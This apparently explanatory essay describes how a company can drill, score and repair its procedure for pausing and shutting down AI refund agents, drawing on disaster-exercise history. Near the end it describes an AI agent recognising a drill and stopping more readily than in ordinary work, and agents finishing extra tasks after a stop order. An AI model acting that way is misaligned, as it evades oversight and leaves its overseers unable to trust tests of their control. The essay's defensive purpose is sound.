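A new model may act faster than the old one or divide its work differently, which can make the existing stop procedure too slow or incomplete. A company that updates its model every week cannot assemble a team each time, but software can send a stop order to a test copy after every update and check the logs. People need to take part only if the test fails, or if the update changes what the agents can do or how quickly they can cause harm.

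Even small new permissions deserve close attention. If the refund agents can now change customers' bank details, the model is the same and the pause button still works, but a mistake may be much harder to reverse. The company should work out a new time budget before it plans the drill.

A real incident gives the people who respond to it more realistic practice than any exercise could. Staff who were not on duty get no practice from it, but they may feel experienced because they have heard so much about it. The company should therefore repeat the exercise with them.

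A triggered exercise can replace the next scheduled one of the same type. If a new model led the company to hold a full stand-down drill in May, it needn't hold the one scheduled for June. Regularly scheduled exercises are still necessary because they catch changes that nobody reported.

### The cost of practising often

The schedule takes 234 hours a year, or about six weeks of one person's working time. The three larger exercises account for 184 of those hours, much of it preparation. Holding the tabletop exercise every month would take 336 hours a year on its own, more than the whole schedule does now. The extra sessions would also need the same few senior people, who would soon start missing them.

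Interruption limits how often the company can practise in production. The yearly production drill in the earlier example paid for itself if it had more than a 15% chance of finding and fixing a fault in the stop procedure. If the company held the drill every quarter, each one would protect it for only three months and would need more than a 60% chance. A drill held three months after the system last passed is unlikely to have that high a chance, unless somebody has changed the system considerably. A drill on a test copy delays no refunds, so it can be worthwhile with a much smaller chance of finding and fixing a fault.

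Fatigue is harder to estimate. An engineer who gets up at 3 a.m. for a drill may do worse work the next day, including on real alerts. One night-time call a year for each authority holder is probably enough, with the other calls during the day or evening. People can also tire of the exercises. If every session uses the same scenario, they will learn the answer and stop thinking, so a company with 20 hours to spare may do better to write new scenarios than to repeat an old one.

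The burden of running exercises is a poor reason to drop the shortest ones, since the monthly practice takes each engineer only two hours a year. If the company has to cut its schedule, it should keep that practice and the phone calls, and postpone the larger exercises until the system or the staff have changed enough to justify them, for perhaps 18 months at most.

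## Scoring an exercise, repairing what it finds, and knowing when it misleads

The refund company's 234 hours of exercises a year will achieve little unless somebody records what went wrong, repairs it and checks the repair. Governments have held large exercises that quite closely matched a later disaster, but had not finished the repairs when it struck.

### A scoring sheet

Suppose the company holds a drill on a test copy. The organisers make nine test agents pay some refunds twice. The money is invented, and it counts as unrecoverable 45 minutes after the first wrong payment. The on-call engineer may pause the agents, but only an authority holder may shut them down. The organisers have asked the director not to answer her phone, so her deputy has to order any shutdown. That day they also send three alerts with harmless causes, such as a jump in refunds due to a promotion.

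The limits for the first four rows come from the company's time budget.

| What the scorers look at | Pass mark, set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody opens the alert within 12 minutes of the first wrong payment | 9 minutes | Pass |
| Deciding | The engineer pauses the agents or declines to within 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Pass |
| Acting | All nine agents pause within 4 minutes | 3 minutes | Pass |
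| Confirming | A colleague confirms the pause from the payment log within 8 minutes | 19 minutes | Fail |
| Fit with the facts | Two scorers separately find the decision reasonable, given what the engineer knew | Both do | Pass |
| Unnecessary stops | The engineer pauses the agents for at most one of the three harmless alerts | One pause, of 11 minutes | Pass |
| Deputy | The deputy orders a shutdown within 15 minutes of the engineer's call, and it takes effect | She gave the order after 6 minutes, but her account could not approve it | Fail |

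The team confirmed the pause after 34 minutes, so it would have passed if the company had set only a 45-minute limit. The separate times show that the agents paused after 15 minutes and that confirming this took another 19, because the colleague had no login for the payment log. If the pause had failed, the team would have had 11 minutes left for a second attempt that took 22 minutes.

The company shouldn't add the rows up, because a score of five out of seven, or 71%, would look respectable even though the deputy could not have shut the agents down in a real incident.

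To judge whether the engineer's decision fitted the facts, the scorers need a list of what she knew when she made it, with the outcome left out. She had seen four duplicate payments and no notice of a promotion. The scorers rate the decision separately from the unnecessary stops, because a reasonable pause can prove unnecessary and a guess can succeed by luck.

Without a row for unnecessary stops, a team could pass every drill by stopping everything. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Three harmless alerts are too few to show how often an engineer stops the agents needlessly, but the company can combine the results of four quarterly drills.

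Setting pass marks beforehand prevents arguments about what the drill was for. Kathy Hsu, an executive at the security company AttackIQ, points out in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects investigation and containment. The problem is real, although her company sells security testing. If the refund company had only written "confirm the pause", the engineer could fairly have claimed a pass based on what her console showed.

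Someone other than the designer should score the exercise. The designer knows which alerts are harmless, so a sensible delay may look to her like a mistake. She has also spent days on the scenario and wants it to work. Someone from finance can record the times, but at least one scorer has to understand the system well enough to ask why the colleague had no login. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, similarly recommends having enough trained staff to find the root causes of failures.

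*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that nobody has established the best way to assess an exercise, although video has given good results. For a drill at a console, a screen recording would let a second scorer check the first scorer's times.

### From a finding to a retest

An after-action report records what an exercise or incident showed and lists repairs, owners and dates. The refund company's report on this drill needs two main entries.

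| Finding | Owner | Date | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague who had to confirm the pause could not open the payment log | Head of payments | Within two weeks | A different colleague confirms a pause from the log within 8 minutes |
| The deputy's account could not approve a shutdown | Head of security | Within two days | Every deputy shuts down one test agent from her own account |

The retest is easy to skip because the repair feels like the end of the job. The head of payments might give a login to the colleague who took part in the drill and mark the task done, while everyone else on the rota still has none. As Hsu writes in FedScoop, closing the ticket shows that somebody completed an action, not that the defence improved.

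An owner needs the authority and money to make the repair. If the head of security can't fix the deputies' accounts in two days, an authority holder should either restrict what the agents may do in the meantime or sign a decision to accept the risk. Otherwise the date will probably slip without anyone deciding that it should.

The report should also list what the drill did not test. This drill ran on a test copy during working hours, so it is no evidence that the deputy would answer at night. Chambers and colleagues say that some organisations hold a second debrief a few weeks after the first, to give participants time to reflect. The second debrief would also be a convenient time to ask the owners what they have repaired.

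### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In 2004 the US government sponsored an exercise about a fictional hurricane, Pam, that left 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. The Senate committee that investigated the response concluded, in the *Overview* of its findings, that Pam had foreshadowed most of Katrina's effects. Officials began producing draft plans from the exercise in early 2005 but had not finished them when Katrina hit. Some officials used ideas from the drafts with some success, but the committee found that officials had ignored many of Pam's warnings or applied them inadequately.

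Having an owner was not enough either. About 100,000 people in New Orleans were thought to have no way to leave on their own. The head of the state transport department had personally accepted its responsibility under Louisiana's emergency plan for arranging evacuation transport, but the committee found that the department had done nothing to prepare. A deadline and a retest, such as asking the department to produce fifty buses one morning, would have exposed this before the storm.

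Britain's Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 21 October 2016 and dealt with an influenza pandemic. Officials concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe one. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, traced what happened to that conclusion:

- **February 2017:** a committee of ministers discusses pandemic influenza without referring to the conclusion. It never meets again.
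- **March 2017:** the government sets up a board to improve readiness, and expects the work to be complete by early 2018.
- **November 2018:** the board meets, and then does not meet for a year.
- **June 2020:** with the Covid-19 pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus are still incomplete.

The government had moved staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers argued that this planning had helped, since it brought in about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could use in the pandemic. But Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. An AI company could easily divert staff in the same way if the engineers who are supposed to repair the stop procedure are also needed for a product launch.

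Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because there was a structure to do the work. Executives may be similarly reassured by a chart that gives every finding an owner, but they would learn more from the number of repairs that have passed a retest. Hallett also criticised officials for using jargon and euphemism to hide unfinished tasks, and said that reports on exercises had become "an end in themselves".

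She believes the UK would have been far better prepared for Covid-19 if officials had acted on past exercises. That is probably right, but implementing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Cygnus covered only influenza, and participants did not practise stopping the virus from spreading at the start. No British exercise before Covid-19 had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. An organisation can fix every fault an exercise reveals and still be unprepared for whatever the scenario left out.

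Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington state, wrote that "lessons learned" almost always end up as "lessons observed". Government inquiries into disasters such as Katrina and Covid-19 may make this look more common than it is, because few people investigate why an emergency went well after an organisation repaired a fault.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

Most evaluations measure participants' confidence, because organisers can hand out a questionnaire before everyone goes home. More than 85% of participants in pandemic tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed afterwards that they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. Confidence has some value if it makes an engineer less afraid to use the pause control. But it is a poor measure of ability, as the programmers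 who were sure about their defective code showed.

Performance in a later exercise is better evidence, since observers can measure it. The resuscitation trial gives good reason to think exercises can improve an individual's skill, but the record for organisations is less encouraging. Hallett found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept revealing the same weaknesses in testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in health and social care. We would expect this if officials held exercises without repairing the weaknesses they found. Even when results improve, participants may only have become better at exercises.

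Evidence from real emergencies is scarce, and large emergencies are too rare for most statistical comparisons. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the US had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes of better responses but little systematic data. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*, countries that took part in regional exercises said the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. However, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them.

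The bombing of the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people, provides a closer test. Two months earlier, local health staff had practised for mass casualties in a tabletop exercise called Elsa and in Socrates, a more realistic exercise in which hospitals handled simulated patients in real time. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing, and compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not.

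People who had taken part felt better prepared by their own training. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 measures of how well the response went, including how effective people thought they themselves had been. When asked directly, 24 of 28 participants in Socrates said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 in Elsa. Some people had attended both, so this is only weak evidence that practising helps more than talking.

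Skryabina and colleagues call their results strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. This is too generous, because the results rest entirely on what people reported about themselves and their organisations, and those with good experiences may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, comparing participants with their colleagues could miss a real benefit, because staff who had practised guided those who had not, and everyone followed a casualty plan that Socrates had tested. The interviews contain the most persuasive evidence. One responder said the exercise had taught them to leave room in the operating theatres for head injuries. Others described problems with the blood supply that the hospital had fixed in the weeks between the exercise and the bombing.

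The police also missed a chance to learn from an exercise. In Winchester Accord, a mock terror attack at a Manchester shopping centre in May 2016, the force duty officer, who runs the early police response, had too much to do. The inquiry into the bombing found that the duty officer on the night was overburdened too, and its chairman called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on what earlier exercises had shown about the burden on this officer. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that the inquiry found some agencies had no system for ensuring staff learned from exercises.

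The hospitals repaired some faults within two months, while the police left a known fault unrepaired for a year. The hospitals and police had different jobs that night, so we can't attribute the difference in their performance to the repairs alone. But the comparison suggests that much of an exercise's value comes from what people do about its findings.

Chambers and colleagues say research on how exercises affect real performance is underdeveloped. They reviewed 15 studies for advice on running exercises, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. None of this research concerns stopping AI systems. A company that holds drills to make its staff better in a crisis is therefore relying on thin evidence from other fields. Using drills to find faults needs less support from research, because a fault such as the deputy's account being unable to approve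 a shutdown is real whether or not the drill taught her anything.

### Good results that mean little

An organisation can hold exercises regularly, pass them and learn nothing.

| Why the result is misleading | A sign of it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know the script | They respond to news before the facilitator announces it | Keep the objective and change the scenario |
| The organisers built the scenario to be passed | Nobody has failed for two years, and every problem has an answer in the plan | Ask an outsider to add a complication |
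| Senior staff did not attend | The notes contain sentences like "the director would approve this" | Mark the decision as untested, and test the director separately |
| Somebody softened the findings | Observers wrote "could not shut down", and the report has "scope to strengthen deputy access" | Attach the original scoring sheet to the report |
| The AI system recognised the test | It obeys more readily in drills than at other times | Compare drills with routine stops |

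An easy scenario is hard to recognise from the results alone, because a well-prepared team also passes. Hallett recommends having an outside "red team" of experts challenge the design of an exercise and ask "what if" questions. The refund company could also plant a fault in the drill, for example by secretly removing one test agent from the list of agents to stop and seeing whether anyone notices that it is still running. If the team passes without finding the agent, the drill is too easy or the scorers aren't looking closely enough.

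An exercise can leave out people at the bottom of an organisation as well as at the top. Only eight of the 42 local groups that coordinate emergency planning took part in Cygnus. At the refund company, a drill without the night clerks would show that the engineers can stop the agents, but not that anyone can process refunds afterwards.

Edits may soften the findings even when nobody intends to deceive. A lawyer removes a sentence that might look bad in court, a press officer replaces "failed", and the head of payments asks for some context. Each change may be defensible, but the chief executive no longer learns from the final report that the deputy couldn't stop the agents. The company could put legal advice in a separate document and keep the account of the faults plain. A court might still order the company to disclose that account, so the company's lawyers will have to accept some risk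 to get the faults repaired.

An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem fire drills don't have. An agent might see the word "exercise" in a message, notice that all the customers have made-up names, and stop promptly because it has learned that testers want this. Its behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do in ordinary work. The company still needs to label its exercises, but it can keep the labels in records the agent cannot read.

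The company also stops its agents for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance. If the agents stop within seconds in drills but often finish another task or two when told to stop for maintenance, the drill results are too favourable. Finding no difference is mildly reassuring, although the agents may treat both kinds of stop as routine. The problem matters much less for a stop that revokes the agents' access.

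### Publishing the results

Outsiders have good reason to want to see exercise results. When a company says it is ready to stop its agents, customers and the public cannot check the claim, and the company's own staff decide what counts as a pass. Publishing the results would also let other organisations learn from the company's mistakes. The body that represents local councils in England obtained the report on Exercise Cygnus only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. Its chief executive told the Covid-19 inquiry that knowing earlier about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

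Companies may reply that publication would help attackers and make staff less candid. Both concerns are reasonable. An engineer who says "I didn't know I was allowed to pause it" has told the company something valuable, but she may keep quiet next time if a journalist quotes her. Lawyers also advise companies to protect after-action reports from disclosure.

The concern about attackers is strongest before the repair. Once every deputy can approve a shutdown, the company gives little away by saying that one of them couldn't in March. Candour is harder to protect, but a report can describe a fault without naming the person who revealed it. Secrecy also has a poor record of getting repairs done, since most of the lessons from Cygnus had not been fully acted on while few people outside government could read about them. We cannot know whether publication would have led officials to act, but it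 would have let outsiders ask about progress.

Hallett recommends that British governments publish a summary of each civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The UK Government (2025) issued an update on this recommendation in June 2025. A company could adopt the same timetable and leave unrepaired weaknesses out of what it publishes, provided it says how many there are.

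A company could also report confidentially, giving an auditor or a regulator the full scoring sheet and publishing only the auditor's statement on how many repairs had passed a retest. The auditor should choose and attend some of the retests, because an auditor who only reads the company's report depends on the people who may have softened it.

According to National Law Review, the American practices of October 2026 similarly encourage companies to voluntarily share information about real control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, after making any reports the law requires. A failed drill on a test copy would probably not count as a near-miss, because no agent came close to causing harm. The agencies would then hear about the deputy's account only if the company chose to tell them.

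Companies could also tell one another about the faults they find. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formal reports to a government body from a continuing exchange, meant for learning and prevention, among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Companies could use such an exchange to describe a fault without giving details that identify their systems. "Check that deputies' accounts can approve a shutdown" would help any company with AI agents but be of little use to an attacker. However, the exchange would not let anyone verify that a particular company had made its repairs.

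Confidential reports work only if the recipient can insist on a repair. The Jersey Evening Post reports that in 2016 an official inspector privately warned an assistant chief constable in Manchester that the duty officer could be overburdened in a terrorist attack. The problem was still there the following May. An auditor should therefore be able to tell the company's board when a repair is overdue, and to tell the public if the board does nothing.
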